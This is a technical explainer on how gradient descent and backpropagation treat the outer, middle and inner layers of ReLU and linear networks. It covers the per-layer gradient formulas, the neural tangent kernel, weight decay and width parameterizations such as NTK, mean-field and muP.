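# How gradient descent treats the outer and inner layers of a neural network, and why depth changes its dynamics

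## Neural networks, layers and gradient descent

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, which a computer sets by comparing the function's outputs with known correct answers. The function might take the pixels of a photograph and return a number near 0 for a dog and near 1 for a cat. The network is built from neurons. Each one receives several numbers, multiplies each number by a weight, adds the products and passes the sum through a fixed function of one variable, called the activation function. The weights are the adjustable parameters. Many networks also give each neuron a bias, a constant added to the sum. A bias acts like a weight on an extra input that always equals 1, so the general formulas below leave biases out.

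The activation functions that matter most for what follows are the rectified linear unit (ReLU) and the linear activation. ReLU, σ(z) = max(0, z), returns its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. The linear activation, σ(z) = z, returns its input unchanged.

Neurons sit in layers, and the outputs of one layer serve as the inputs of the next. A hidden layer is a layer of neurons between the network's input and its output, and its width is the number of neurons in it. Hidden layers let a network compute functions that a single threshold neuron, which fires when its weighted sum passes a threshold, cannot. One example is the function of two inputs u and v, each 0 or 1, that outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A single threshold neuron can only split the four possible inputs with a straight line, and no line separates the two that should give 1 from the two that should give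 0. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, builds the function from three threshold neurons in two layers. With ReLU, two hidden neurons are enough. One computes max(0, u + v), the other computes max(0, u + v − 1), and the output is the first minus twice the second.

Without the bend in the activation function, extra layers would add nothing to what a network can compute. If every neuron is linear, two layers multiply the input by one matrix and then by another, which is the same as multiplying it by a single matrix. Theorists still study linear networks, where depth can change training even though it doesn't change which functions the network can compute. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) points out that training a linear network is a nonlinear process, and that the process changes with each added hidden layer.

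### Notation and the counting of layers

The main object is a network with two hidden layers and a single number as output:

f(x) = a · σ(W₂ σ(W₁ x))

We evaluate the formula from the inside out. The input x is a list of d numbers. The matrix W₁ has d columns and m₁ rows, one for each neuron of the first hidden layer. Applying σ to each entry of W₁x gives that layer's outputs, h₁ = σ(W₁x). Multiplying h₁ by the matrix W₂, which has m₂ rows and m₁ columns, and applying σ again gives the second hidden layer's outputs, h₂ = σ(W₂h₁). The network's output is the sum of the entries of h₂, weighted by the m₂ entries of the vector a, so f(x) = a · h₂. A hidden layer's outputs are also called features, because they are the description of the input that the next layer uses.

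Removing W₂ leaves the network with one hidden layer:

f(x) = a · σ(W₁ x)

The vector a is the outer layer in both formulas, and every layer of weights before it is an inner layer. W₂ is also a middle layer, meaning it joins one hidden layer to another. The smaller network has no middle layer.

The exact formulas vary between papers. *Provable Guarantees for Nonlinear Feature Learning in Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2023) uses nearly the same function as the first one, but adds biases in the second hidden layer and divides the final sum by that layer's width. Factors of this kind have large effects on training.

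The widths of the layers determine how the weights are divided among them. Hanada trains a deliberately tiny network on images of handwritten digits, with 784 pixels as input, two hidden layers of four neurons each and ten outputs, one per digit. It has 3,136 weights in the first layer, 16 in the middle and 40 in the outer layer, and it classifies more than 80% of the images correctly. A model with no hidden layer gets about 90% on the same images, so the narrow hidden layers reduce accuracy. With 1,000 neurons in each hidden layer and a single output, the network would have 784,000 weights in the first layer, a million in the middle and a thousand in the outer layer. The number of weights in the middle layer grows with the square of the hidden width, while the numbers in the other two grow in proportion to it.

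Depth is the number of layers. Papers count layers differently, so the same name can refer to networks of different depth. This report counts layers of weights, so the network with W₁, W₂ and a has three layers, and the network without W₂ has two. This convention is the usual one in recent theory, including Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2025), *The Computational Advantage of Depth*, and Rawal and DeWeese (2026), *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*. Saxe and colleagues instead count layers of neurons, including the input. Their "three layer network" has an input, one hidden layer and an output, which makes it a two-layer network here.

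The words "shallow" and "deep" are also ambiguous. Hanada calls a network deep if it has at least two hidden layers, while the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls networks with up to three hidden layers shallow. The three-layer network above is therefore deep by Hanada's definition but shallow by the textbook's.

### Gradient descent

Training needs a measure of how wrong the network is. Given n examples, each an input xᵢ with a target yᵢ, the residual on an example is the output minus the target, f(xᵢ) − yᵢ. The squared loss averages the squares of the residuals, with a customary factor of one half:

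L = (1/2n) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

The gradient of the loss is the list of its partial derivatives, one per weight. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss changes when that weight increases slightly and the others stay put. Gradient descent moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − η × (derivative of L with respect to that weight)

The positive number η is the learning rate. If η is small enough, each step lowers the loss by roughly η times the squared length of the gradient. The computer then recalculates the gradient at the new weights and takes another step.

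A model with one weight and one training example shows this. Let f(x) = wx, with input 2 and target 6, so the correct weight is w = 3. At w = 1 the output is 2, the residual is −4, the loss is 8 and its derivative is −8. A learning rate of 0.1 moves the weight to 1.8 and cuts the loss to 2.88. A learning rate of 0.6 moves the weight past 3 to 5.8 and raises the loss to 15.68, and the next step overshoots by even more. The loss shrinks at every step if the learning rate η is below 0.5 and grows if it is above 0.5. This threshold is 2 divided by the curvature of the loss (its second derivative), which is 4 here.

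When the output is linear in the weights, as in this example, the squared loss is convex, and gradient descent with a suitable learning rate reaches a minimum. In a network, the layers multiply one another, and the loss is no longer convex. Take f(x) = awx, with input 1 and target 1. The weights a = w = 1 and a = w = −1 both fit perfectly, but the point halfway between them, a = w = 0, gives a loss of one half. The gradient there is also zero, because changing either weight does nothing while the other is zero, so gradient descent that starts there never moves. This is one reason why training starts from random weights. Another is that two hidden neurons with identical incoming and outgoing weights receive identical updates, so they stay identical.

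Two variants come up constantly. Stochastic gradient descent computes the gradient on a small random batch of examples, drawn afresh at each step, instead of on the whole set. Each step is far cheaper and somewhat noisy. Gradient flow goes the other way, towards mathematical convenience: it is the limit of infinitely small steps, in which the weights move continuously and obey a differential equation,

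dW/dt = −∂L/∂W

with one such equation for every layer. Under gradient flow the loss can never rise. Hanada notes that the stochastic and full versions of gradient descent become equivalent as the learning rate goes to zero, so gradient flow is a common idealization of both. Saxe and colleagues used it to obtain exact learning curves for linear networks, and a good share of the theorems about deeper networks assume it.

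Gradient flow is an idealization that leaves out a known effect of step size. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which ordinary gradient descent on the full training set pushes the largest curvature of the loss up to about 2/η, the same threshold as in the one-weight example. The curvature then stays near that value, and training continues without diverging. Gradient flow has no step size and so no such threshold. The paper also reports that gradient flow with an added penalty on curvature tracks the real trajectories closely, which suggests that plain gradient flow captures much of the training dynamics but not all of it.

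### Backpropagation

Gradient descent uses the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight at every step. Backpropagation computes all these derivatives in one forward and one backward pass, and the backward pass takes about as much computation as the forward one. Estimating each derivative separately, by nudging one weight and running the network again to see how the loss changes, would take about a million runs per step for a network with a million weights.

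The method applies the chain rule of calculus backwards from the output. A weight deep inside the network affects the loss only through the neuron it feeds, which directly affects only the layer above, and so on up to the output. Each route from that neuron to the output therefore contributes a product of local derivatives, and the weight's derivative is the sum of these products. Many routes share their upper portions, and starting at the output lets the computer calculate each shared portion once.

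In the three-layer network, the forward sweep computes and stores h₁, h₂ and f(x), along with the weighted sum inside each neuron. The backward sweep first combines the residual with the stored h₂ to get the derivatives for a. It then works back through a and the slope of the activation function at each neuron in the second hidden layer to find how strongly the output responds to that neuron's weighted sum. This response is the neuron's backward signal. Combined with the residual and the stored h₁, it gives the derivatives for W₂. Repeating the step through W₂ and the slopes in the first hidden layer gives the backward signals there, which combine with the residual and the input x to give the derivatives for W₁. After computing the derivatives for every layer, the procedure updates all the weights at once, so each layer's update uses the old values of the others.

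Each extra layer multiplies the backward signal by another set of weights and activation-function slopes, which can shrink or enlarge it.

Several people had derived backpropagation before Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) popularized it in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*. The three emphasized its effect on the hidden neurons more than its speed. As the weights adjust, hidden neurons come to represent features of the task that nobody specified in advance. Earlier training methods, such as the one for single-layer perceptrons, could not create features this way.

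### One hidden layer in theory, many in practice

A two-layer network with a wide enough hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired. Depth may still be useful, because the theorem guarantees only that good weights exist. Hanada notes that it does not establish how many neurons they require, a number that may be enormous, or whether gradient descent can find them.

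Researchers studying depth long focused on constructing functions that a deeper network can represent compactly and a shallower one cannot. Nichani and colleagues object that gradient descent often fails to learn these functions even on the deeper network, so the constructions offer little insight into training. Dandi and colleagues similarly note that deep networks perform better in almost all practical settings, but that it remains unclear how their advantages in representation carry over to networks trained by gradient descent.

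Work on training itself has mostly dealt with one hidden layer. *Learning One-hidden-layer ReLU Networks via Gradient Descent* (2018), typical of its time, proves that gradient descent can recover the weights of a two-layer ReLU network, up to a statistical error, from a number of examples roughly proportional to the input dimension. The guarantee requires Gaussian inputs and does not cover random initialization. The paper expresses the hope that the result will shed light on deep networks, but leaves networks with more hidden layers to future work. Five years later, Nichani and colleagues still described existing analyses of feature learning as largely restricted to two-layer networks, and *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks* (2026) ranks the two-layer network among the most popular models in the field.

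Simon and thirteen co-authors give the broadest recent account of the theory of training. They argue that a science of training, which they call "learning mechanics", is emerging. As evidence they cite solvable special cases, informative limits such as infinite width, simple empirical laws, a growing understanding of how learning rates and other settings should scale, and behaviour that recurs across very different networks. They also call present understanding primitive and say that theory plays little part in day-to-day practice, an admission that deserves some weight because they are optimistic about the field. The two main models they identify each leave out part of the problem. Deep linear networks keep the interaction between layers but can compute only linear functions of the input. Linearized networks, which replace the network by its first-order approximation around the starting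 weights, can compute nonlinear functions but have almost no interaction between layers. No general solvable model has both properties yet, and this is the first open problem the survey lists. Rawal and DeWeese describe the field similarly in their research paper, with shallow nonlinear networks and deep linear ones well studied and deep nonlinear ones still hard to analyse.

The two formulas show the obstacle. In a two-layer network, W₁ acts on the raw input, which stays fixed during training, and its backward signal passes through a single layer of weights. In a three-layer network, the inputs h₁ to W₂ change as W₁ trains, and the backward signals to W₂ change as a trains. A proof that relies on the trained layer having fixed inputs may fail here, or it may still work but with different numbers. *Balancing Learning Rates Across Layers* (2026) gives an example of the second case, analysing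 the first two steps of gradient descent in linear networks of width h that start from random orthogonal weight matrices. For two layers, the analysis allows learning rates up to the order of h√h. For three layers, with the output weights frozen, the limit drops to the order of h. At a width of 10,000, that is lower by a factor of about a hundred, ignoring constants.

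## How the gradients of outer and inner layers differ in form

Backpropagation produces gradient formulas with different properties for the outer and inner layers, although it applies the same chain rule to both. Consider the three-layer network f(x) = a · σ(W₂ σ(W₁ x)) and a single training example (x, y), with residual r = f(x) − y and loss ½r². The first hidden layer computes the weighted sums z₁ = W₁x and the activations h₁ = σ(z₁), and the second computes z₂ = W₂h₁ and h₂ = σ(z₂). Every weight affects the loss only through the output, so the derivative of the loss with respect to a weight is r times the derivative of the output with respect to that weight.

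### The three gradients

The output is a · h₂, so raising one entry of a by a small amount raises the output by that amount times the matching entry of h₂:

∂L/∂a = r h₂

In the middle layer, the weight in row j and column k of W₂ joins neuron k of the first hidden layer to neuron j of the second. Raising it by δ raises neuron j's weighted sum by δ times the k-th entry of h₁. The slope of the activation function, σ′, converts this into a change in neuron j's output, and the outer weight aⱼ converts that into a change in f. Collecting all the entries gives

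∂L/∂W₂ = r b₂ h₁ᵀ, with b₂ = a ⊙ σ′(z₂)

The symbol ⊙ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of two lists. The vector b₂ holds the backward signals of the second hidden layer. The outer product b₂h₁ᵀ is a matrix whose entry in row j and column k is the j-th entry of b₂ times the k-th entry of h₁.

A first-layer weight reaches the output through every neuron of the second hidden layer, so its derivative adds up all those routes:

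∂L/∂W₁ = r b₁ xᵀ, with b₁ = σ′(z₁) ⊙ (W₂ᵀ b₂)

W₂ᵀ is the transpose of W₂, with rows and columns exchanged. It carries signals from the second hidden layer back to the first along the same connections that the forward pass uses. Pham and Nguyen (2021), in *Global Convergence of Three-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean Field Regime*, give the same three gradients for a slightly more general network, with averages over neurons instead of the sums used here.

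In a two-layer network, with wⱼ for the incoming weights of hidden neuron j, the gradients are shorter:

∂L/∂aⱼ = r σ(wⱼ · x)

∂L/∂wⱼ = r aⱼ σ′(wⱼ · x) x

Each of these gradients is the product of the residual, a backward signal and the layer's input. For the outer layer, the backward signal is 1, because the derivative of the output with respect to itself is 1. This form tightly constrains the gradient from a single example. With 1,000 neurons in each hidden layer, the gradient of W₂ has a million entries, but they are all determined by the residual, the 1,000 entries of the backward signal b₂ and the 1,000 entries of the layer's input h₁.

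The layers differ in which of the two factors can change during training. For a three-layer ReLU network, where σ′ is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one:

| Layer | What enters it | Backward signal |
|---|---|---|
| First (W₁) | x, which stays fixed | b₁, which changes as W₂ and a train and as neurons switch on or off |
| Middle (W₂) | h₁, which changes as W₁ trains | b₂, which changes as a trains and as neurons switch on or off |
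| Outer (a) | h₂, which changes as W₁ and W₂ train | 1, which stays fixed |

A two-layer network has only a first and a last layer, so the gradient of each layer has one fixed factor, while the gradient of a middle layer in a deeper network has none.

### Convexity, locality and sign

With the inner layers frozen, h₂ is a fixed list of numbers for each example, and the output is linear in a. Training a alone is ordinary least squares, a convex problem that gradient descent can solve. Training an inner layer may not be a convex problem, even when all the other layers are frozen. For example, a single ReLU neuron with outer weight 1, input 1 and target 1 has loss ½(max(0, w) − 1)², where w is its incoming weight. The loss is ½ at w = −1 and 0 at w = 1, so if it were convex, it would be at most ¼ at the midpoint, w = 0, but it is ½ there. The loss is also flat for every negative w, so gradient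 descent that starts there never changes w.

The activation function causes this difference. In a linear network, the output is linear in each layer's weights when the other layers are fixed, so training one layer alone is convex. The same is true of a ReLU network for weight changes small enough that no neuron switches on or off. Training several layers together is non-convex in both kinds of network.

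The outer weights also appear as factors in every inner gradient, but they affect their own gradient only through r. If a starts at zero, b₂ and b₁ are also zero, so the first step of gradient descent changes only the outer layer. The inner layers begin to train on the second step.

Depth also changes how much of the network a neuron's gradient depends on. A hidden neuron in a two-layer network needs its own incoming weights, its own outer weight, the input and r. The other neurons matter to it only because they contribute to r. In a three-layer network, the backward signal of first-layer neuron k is

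σ′(z₁ₖ) Σⱼ W₂ⱼₖ aⱼ σ′(z₂ⱼ)

The sum includes every neuron in the second hidden layer, and each slope σ′(z₂ⱼ) in it depends on a weighted sum over the whole first hidden layer. Two first-layer neurons can therefore alter each other's gradients even when the residual is unchanged. The weights also no longer split into separate groups, one for each neuron, because each middle weight goes out of one hidden neuron and into another.

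With ReLU, this sum also allows the backward signal of a first-layer neuron in a three-layer network to change sign between inputs. In a two-layer network, a hidden neuron's backward signal is aⱼ when the neuron is active and 0 otherwise, so at any moment in training it has the same sign for every input that activates the neuron. Suppose instead that a first-layer neuron in a three-layer network feeds two second-layer neurons, and the products of middle and outer weights along the two routes are 1 and −1.5. Its backward signal is 1 on an input that activates only the first of the two, and 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 on an input that activates both. Raising the neuron's output would therefore raise f on the first input and lower it on the second.

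### Weight times gradient

A network with one neuron per layer gives a numerical example of all three formulas. Let f(x) = w₃w₂w₁x, with w₁ = 2, w₂ = 0.5, w₃ = 0.1, input 1 and target 1. The weighted sums are all positive, so ReLU and linear activations give the same results. The hidden values are 2 and 1, the output is 0.1 and the residual is −0.9.

| Weight | Value | Gradient | Weight × gradient |
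|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 2 | −0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 1 = −0.045 | −0.09 |
| w₂ | 0.5 | −0.9 × 0.1 × 2 = −0.18 | −0.09 |
| w₃ | 0.1 | −0.9 × 1 = −0.9 | −0.09 |

The outer gradient is 20 times the first layer's because of the sizes of the weights, not their positions. Swapping the 2 and the 0.1 would swap the two gradients and leave the output unchanged. In a chain like this, the smallest weight always has the largest gradient.

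The last column is an instance of a general rule. In a ReLU or linear network without biases, multiplying each weight in a layer by its derivative and adding the products gives the same total for every layer:

Σ (weight × derivative of the loss) = r f(x)

In the chain, r f(x) is −0.9 × 0.1 = −0.09. For the outer layer, the sum of each weight times its gradient is a · (r h₂) = r f(x). For the middle layer, the sum is r b₂ · z₂, or r Σⱼ aⱼ σ′(z₂ⱼ) z₂ⱼ. ReLU and linear activations satisfy σ′(z)z = σ(z), so this equals r Σⱼ aⱼ σ(z₂ⱼ) = r f(x). Applying the same substitution again gives r f(x) for the first layer. With many examples, the sum for each layer is the average of rᵢ f(xᵢ).

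*Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* (Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues, 2020) proves the rule for any differentiable loss. It also proves the rule for networks with biases, where the sum includes the bias terms of that layer and the later ones. The paper also proves a finer version, in which the total over each hidden neuron's incoming weights equals the total over its outgoing weights. *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (Du, Hu and Lee, 2018) had already used this equality to derive a conservation law for gradient flow.

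The rule fails for activation functions that level off, such as the hyperbolic tangent. At z = 2, σ(z) is about 0.96, but σ′(z)z is about 0.14. Neurons whose activation is levelling off contribute far less to the totals of the layers below them than to the total of the layer above.

Because the products of weight and gradient have the same total in each layer, their average is smaller in larger layers. If the middle layer has a million weights and the outer layer has a thousand, the average product is a thousand times larger in the outer layer. Tanaka and colleagues use this to explain a failure in pruning, which means deleting weights to make a network smaller. Some pruning methods score each weight by a quantity related to this product and delete the weights with the lowest scores. When applied in a single pass to VGG-19, an image-recognition network, these methods can delete the entire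 largest layer, leaving the network unable to train. However, the rule constrains only the sum of the products in each layer, and positive and negative products can cancel, so it doesn't determine the length of any layer's gradient.

### How one step changes the outputs

The gradients describe how the weights move, but the quantity of interest is usually the output. One small step of gradient descent on n examples changes the weights by −η/n times the sum of rᵢ∇f(xᵢ), where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to all the weights. To first order, the output at any input x′ then changes by

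−(η/n) Σᵢ K(x′, xᵢ) rᵢ, with K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

Theorists call K the neural tangent kernel. It measures how far a step taken to correct one example moves the output on another. Each layer's part of ∇f is an outer product, and the dot product of two outer products is a product of two ordinary dot products. The kernel therefore splits into one term per layer:

K(x, x′) = (x · x′)(b₁ · b₁′) + (h₁ · h₁′)(b₂ · b₂′) + h₂ · h₂′

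Primes mark quantities computed at x′. Each term multiplies an overlap of forward features by an overlap of backward signals, and the backward overlap is 1 for the outer layer. *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2022) writes the kernel in this form for a network of any depth.

In the scalar chain, the three terms are 1 × 0.05² = 0.0025 for the first layer, 2² × 0.1² = 0.04 for the middle layer and 1 for the outer layer, which add up to 1.0425. A step with learning rate 0.1 should raise the output by about 0.1 × 1.0425 × 0.9 = 0.094, with 96% of that coming from the outer layer. The actual step moves the weights to 2.0045, 0.518 and 0.19, and the output rises from 0.1 to 0.197. This is slightly more than predicted because all three weights change at once.

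A step on one example can change the output on another through a given layer only if both overlaps are nonzero. Two images with no lit pixels in common have x · x′ = 0, so to first order a step on one cannot change the output on the other through W₁. It can still change that output through W₂ if some first-layer neurons are active on both images.

In a two-layer ReLU network, the backward overlap is the sum of aⱼ² over the neurons active on both inputs, so it is never negative. In the first layer of a three-layer network, the overlap can be negative because the backward signals can change sign between inputs. An update to W₁ that raises the output on one example may then lower it on a similar example.

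If K stayed constant, this formula would predict the outputs throughout training. K is nearly constant in the kernel regime. Outside that regime, K changes along with the features and backward signals, so predicting the outputs also requires equations for those.

### Equations for training without the weights

The number of extra quantities those equations need depends on depth. Nordio (2026) works out this dependence for ReLU networks with squared loss in *Learning Dynamics Reveal a Hierarchy of Weight-Induced Layerwise Gram Metrics*, a draft research note from June. In the note, the network's output is the average of the last hidden layer's neurons, so the outer weights are all equal and stay fixed during training.

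With one hidden layer, the update to a neuron's activation on one training example can be written without the weights. It depends on the overlaps between training inputs, the residuals and the examples on which the neuron is active. Given the targets, the activations determine both the residuals and the examples on which the neuron is active. The kernel for two inputs reduces to their overlap times the share of hidden neurons active on both. The overlap never changes, so the kernel changes only when neurons switch on or off.

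Nordio calls this closure exact, a claim that is better supported for the weighted sums than for the activations. The weighted sums are linear in W₁, so their update is exact for steps of any size, and their signs show which neurons are active. In Nordio's final equation for the activations, a neuron whose activation is zero for some example also has an update of zero there, so it stays off for that example, although real training can switch it back on.

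With a second hidden layer, whose weights are W₂, the update to the first layer's activations contains the backward signals W₂ᵀb₂, so these also need an equation. If no neuron crosses its threshold during the step, the backward signal for an example changes by a weighted sum of the first layer's activations on the training examples. Each training example is weighted by its residual and by the number of second-layer neurons active on both it and the given example. Even under this assumption, the equations for the individual second-layer activations contain W₂, because changes in the first layer reach them through it. Only the output, which is their average, has an equation without explicit weights.

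With three hidden layers, activations and backward signals are no longer enough. The first layer's backward signals now change partly because those of the second layer do, and the latter change in proportion to the second layer's activations. Those activations are W₂h₁ with the inactive neurons set to zero. Passing them back through W₂ᵀ produces the matrix

G = W₂ᵀ D W₂

Here D is a diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries are 1 for second-layer neurons active on both examples in a pair and 0 for the rest. G sends a first-layer signal up through the middle weights and back down. Adding a fourth hidden layer nests one version of this operation inside another, and further layers add more nesting.

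Freezing the outer layer affects where these matrices first appear. If a is trained as well, a three-layer network already needs G. The gradient step changes a by a multiple of h₂ = σ(W₂h₁), and the backward signal W₂ᵀb₂ contains a, so W₂ again appears once in the forward pass and once in the backward pass. The need for G depends on how many layers are trained, and in both cases it begins with the third.

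At any depth, the kernel is a sum over layers of feature overlaps times backward overlaps, although depth complicates the equations for these overlaps. Nordio infers the general formula from networks with one to four hidden layers, but the chain rule gives it directly. The rest of the note deserves more caution because it works to first order in the step size, neglects threshold crossings and has no experiments. Nordio also says that activations, backward signals and matrices like G do not fully determine the dynamics, which also depend on the forward passage through the weights.

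### Closure at infinite width

Bordelon and Pehlevan derive closed equations for networks of any depth, with a trained outer layer, by letting the width go to infinity. The individual weights then matter only through their statistics. Each neuron in a layer behaves like an independent draw from one joint distribution of weighted sums and backward signals, and the overlaps that make up K no longer depend on the random start. The distribution and the overlaps determine each other, so Bordelon and Pehlevan solve for both together. Physicists call this approach dynamical mean-field theory.

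For one training example, a neuron's weighted sum h and its backward signal z, taken before multiplication by the neuron's own slope, obey

h(t) = u(t) + γ₀ ∫₀ᵗ [A(t,s) − r(s) Φ(t,s)] σ′(h(s)) z(s) ds

z(t) = v(t) + γ₀ ∫₀ᵗ [B(t,s) − r(s) G(t,s)] σ(h(s)) ds

The first term in each line, u or v, is a random Gaussian function of time that comes from the initial weights. The integrals accumulate the effect of training up to time t. Φ is the overlap of the features in the layer below at times t and s, and G (unrelated to Nordio's matrix) is the overlap of the backward signals in the layer above. γ₀ sets the strength of feature learning. At γ₀ = 0, the integrals vanish and the kernel stays fixed.

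A and B come from the middle layers. Every training step uses the initial W₂ in the forward pass and its transpose in the backward pass. After some training, the first layer's features depend on signals passed back through W₂ᵀ, so they are no longer independent of W₂ when it multiplies them in the forward pass. A and B account for this dependence. Both are zero in a two-layer network, which has no random matrix between hidden layers, and they first appear when there is a second hidden layer.

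Earlier theories of signals in deep networks often set A and B to zero, in effect treating the forward and backward weights as unrelated random matrices. This works at the start of training and when γ₀ is small. Bordelon and Pehlevan tested the simplification on a linear network with five hidden layers of 1,000 neurons and γ₀ = 1, and found that the full theory tracked the actual loss but the simplified version did not. They also compared the theory with a three-hidden-layer tanh network, using ten CIFAR-10 images. The predicted and measured overlaps agreed almost perfectly at widths of about 500 and above.

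The two-layer linear network has a solution short enough to write down. If the training inputs are orthogonal and suitably scaled, the length Δ of the error vector obeys

dΔ/dt = −2 √(1 + γ₀²(y − Δ)²) Δ

where y is the length of the target vector. The factor 2 counts the layers, which contribute equally. At γ₀ = 0 the error decays at a constant rate. With γ₀y = 3, the rate grows by a factor of √10, about 3.2, by the end of training, because the features have aligned with the targets. Deeper networks change their features more: for small γ₀, the relative change in K grows in proportion to the number of hidden layers times γ₀².

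With P examples and T time steps, solving the theory's equations takes on the order of P³T³ operations, or about 10¹⁸ for a thousand of each. This is less computation than training a real network only when the width far exceeds P × T. Bordelon and Pehlevan acknowledge that their derivation uses heuristic methods from physics and assumes that P and T stay fixed as the width grows. Practical training, with millions of examples and finite widths, falls outside that assumption. Their theory removes the weights by averaging over infinitely many neurons, while Nordio keeps the width finite but cannot remove them completely.

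### Weight decay

Products of weights and gradients also determine the effect of weight decay, a common technique that shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step. It corresponds to adding (λ/2) times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. When every weight shrinks by a small fraction, any function of the weights decreases by about that fraction times the sum of each weight multiplied by its gradient. In a ReLU network without biases, each layer contributes f(x) to this sum for the output f(x), so cutting every weight in a three-layer network by 1% shrinks the output by about 3%.

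This has a neat consequence, which Bordelon and Pehlevan report. When training with weight decay comes to rest, the pull of the data on the weights exactly balances the shrinkage. Taking the dot product of both sides with ∇f(x) gives, for a network of ℓ layers,

λ ℓ f(x) = −(1/n) Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) rᵢ

The trained network is thus a kernel regression, a standard linear method, using its own final kernel. The effective penalty strength is λℓ, which increases with depth.

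Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent*, apply a similar argument to a different quantity and find a difference between outer and inner weights. In their residual networks, each block adds a correction of the form W_out σ(W_in u) to its input u and passes the result on. A linear layer follows the last block. They use "outer" for the weights outside the activation function σ in each block, so every block has outer weights, as does the network's final layer.

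The quantity is the prediction variation V. Wang and colleagues divide the input space into cells, one around each training input. For each block, V is the average squared difference between the block's contribution to the output at a point in the cell and its contribution at the training input. A large V means that the function swings widely between training points. For a block's own outer weights,

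⟨∇V, W_out⟩ = 2V

where the brackets denote the sum of weight times derivative. The identity is exact because the block's contribution is linear in W_out and V squares it. The final layer satisfies the same identity. For inner weights the analysis gives only an inequality,

⟨∇V, W_in⟩ ≥ 2sV − Cε

Here s is the local exponent with which the block's output scales as W_in grows, C is a constant, and ε bounds how far the block departs from exact scaling. Shrinking the outer weights by 1% therefore cuts V by about 2%, while the guarantee for the inner weights holds only up to an error.

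Depth blurs this distinction because the outer weights of an earlier block reach a later block's contribution through the later block's activation function. For that contribution, they too satisfy only an inequality with an error term. Wang and colleagues add up the effects and find that weight decay shrinks their bound on V geometrically, down to a remainder. The part of the remainder that comes from inexact scaling grows with the block's position in the network. They connect this with observations that later layers settle later in training, but say the result does not imply a strict order.

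The analysis requires smooth activation functions, so it excludes ReLU, for which the inner weights would scale exactly wherever the function's slope is nonzero. It also bounds the variation of the predictions, not the loss. Driving V to zero would make the network nearly constant within each cell, which helps only if the target function is nearly constant there too.

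## How width sets the size of each layer's gradient

The three gradient formulas hold at any width, but the size of their entries depends on the width and on how we write the network. The function f(x) = vx with v = 0.01 is the same as f(x) = 0.01ux with u = 1. The derivative of the output is x with respect to v and 0.01x with respect to u, so the gradient for u is 100 times smaller. At equal learning rates, a step on u changes the output 10,000 times less than a step on v, because the factor of 0.01 shrinks both the gradient and the effect of the change in u. Raising the learning rate for u by a factor of 10,000 makes the two versions train identically.

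Comparing gradient sizes between layers therefore makes sense only within a parameterization, a rule for how initial weights, multipliers and learning rates scale with the network's size. *Training Integrable Parameterizations of Deep Neural Networks in the Infinite-Width Limit* (Hajjar, Chizat and Giraud, 2021) puts the main ones into a common form. Every trainable weight starts as a draw from the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so its size is of order one. Before using a layer's weights, the network multiplies them by a fixed power of the width m. Each layer's learning rate is a base rate times another power of m.

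### Three parameterizations

The table gives the rules for a three-layer network with m neurons in each hidden layer, omitting constants that do not depend on m. The initial size is the typical size of a weight after the multiplication.

| Scaling | Initial size: first, middle, outer | Learning rate: first, middle, outer |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel (NTK) | 1, 1/√m, 1/√m | 1, 1, 1 |
| Mean-field | 1, 1/m, 1/m | m, m², m |
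| Maximal update (μP) | 1, 1/√m, 1/m | m, m, m |

The powers of m come from how m numbers of order one add up. Their total is about √m if their signs are random, because most of the sum cancels, and about m if their signs agree. A factor of 1/√m therefore keeps a random sum at order one, and 1/m does the same when the signs agree.

Kernel scaling, also called neural tangent kernel (NTK) scaling, uses a factor of 1/√m in every layer after the first, so all signals start at order one. The output is a sum of m features with weights of about 1/√m. If every feature moves by about 1/√m in the direction that reduces the loss, the output moves by about m × 1/√m × 1/√m = 1. A very wide network can therefore fit the data while each feature barely changes, which is called the kernel regime.

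Yang and Hu introduced μP, the maximal update parametrization, in 2021. It shrinks the outer weights to about 1/m and raises all three learning rates by a factor of m. The hidden layers can then change the output only if their features move by order one. The name refers to the aim of making every layer's updates as large as possible without the signals blowing up.

Mean-field scaling uses 1/m in the middle layer as well, so every neuron after the first hidden layer averages its inputs. In a two-layer network, which has no middle layer, mean-field scaling and μP are the same rule, as Hajjar and colleagues point out. In a three-layer network, they differ in the initial size of the middle weights. A training step changes a middle weight by about 1/m under either rule. At a width of 1,000, that is 0.001, while the initial middle weights under μP are about 0.03. The small changes still matter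 because they line up with the features, so a thousand changes of 0.001 add up to about 1. A thousand initial weights of 0.03 also add up to a magnitude of only about 1, because they are random and mostly cancel.

### The small gradient of the middle layer

With the multipliers written out, the three-layer network under mean-field scaling is

f(x) = (1/m) Σⱼ aⱼ σ(z₂ⱼ), with z₂ⱼ = (1/m) Σₖ W₂ⱼₖ h₁ₖ and h₁ = σ(W₁x)

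The chain rule gives the derivatives for the trainable weights:

∂L/∂aⱼ = (1/m) r σ(z₂ⱼ)

∂L/∂W₂ⱼₖ = (1/m²) r aⱼ σ′(z₂ⱼ) h₁ₖ

∂L/∂W₁ₖᵢ = (1/m) r σ′(z₁ₖ) xᵢ × [(1/m) Σⱼ aⱼ σ′(z₂ⱼ) W₂ⱼₖ]

A change in an outer weight passes through one average on its way to the output, so the weight's derivative has one factor of 1/m. A change in a middle weight passes through two averages, which gives two factors. A change in a first-layer weight also passes through two averages, but it reaches the output through all m neurons of the second hidden layer. Summing over these neurons cancels one factor of 1/m. The remaining factor multiplies the bracket in the last formula, which is an average of order one.

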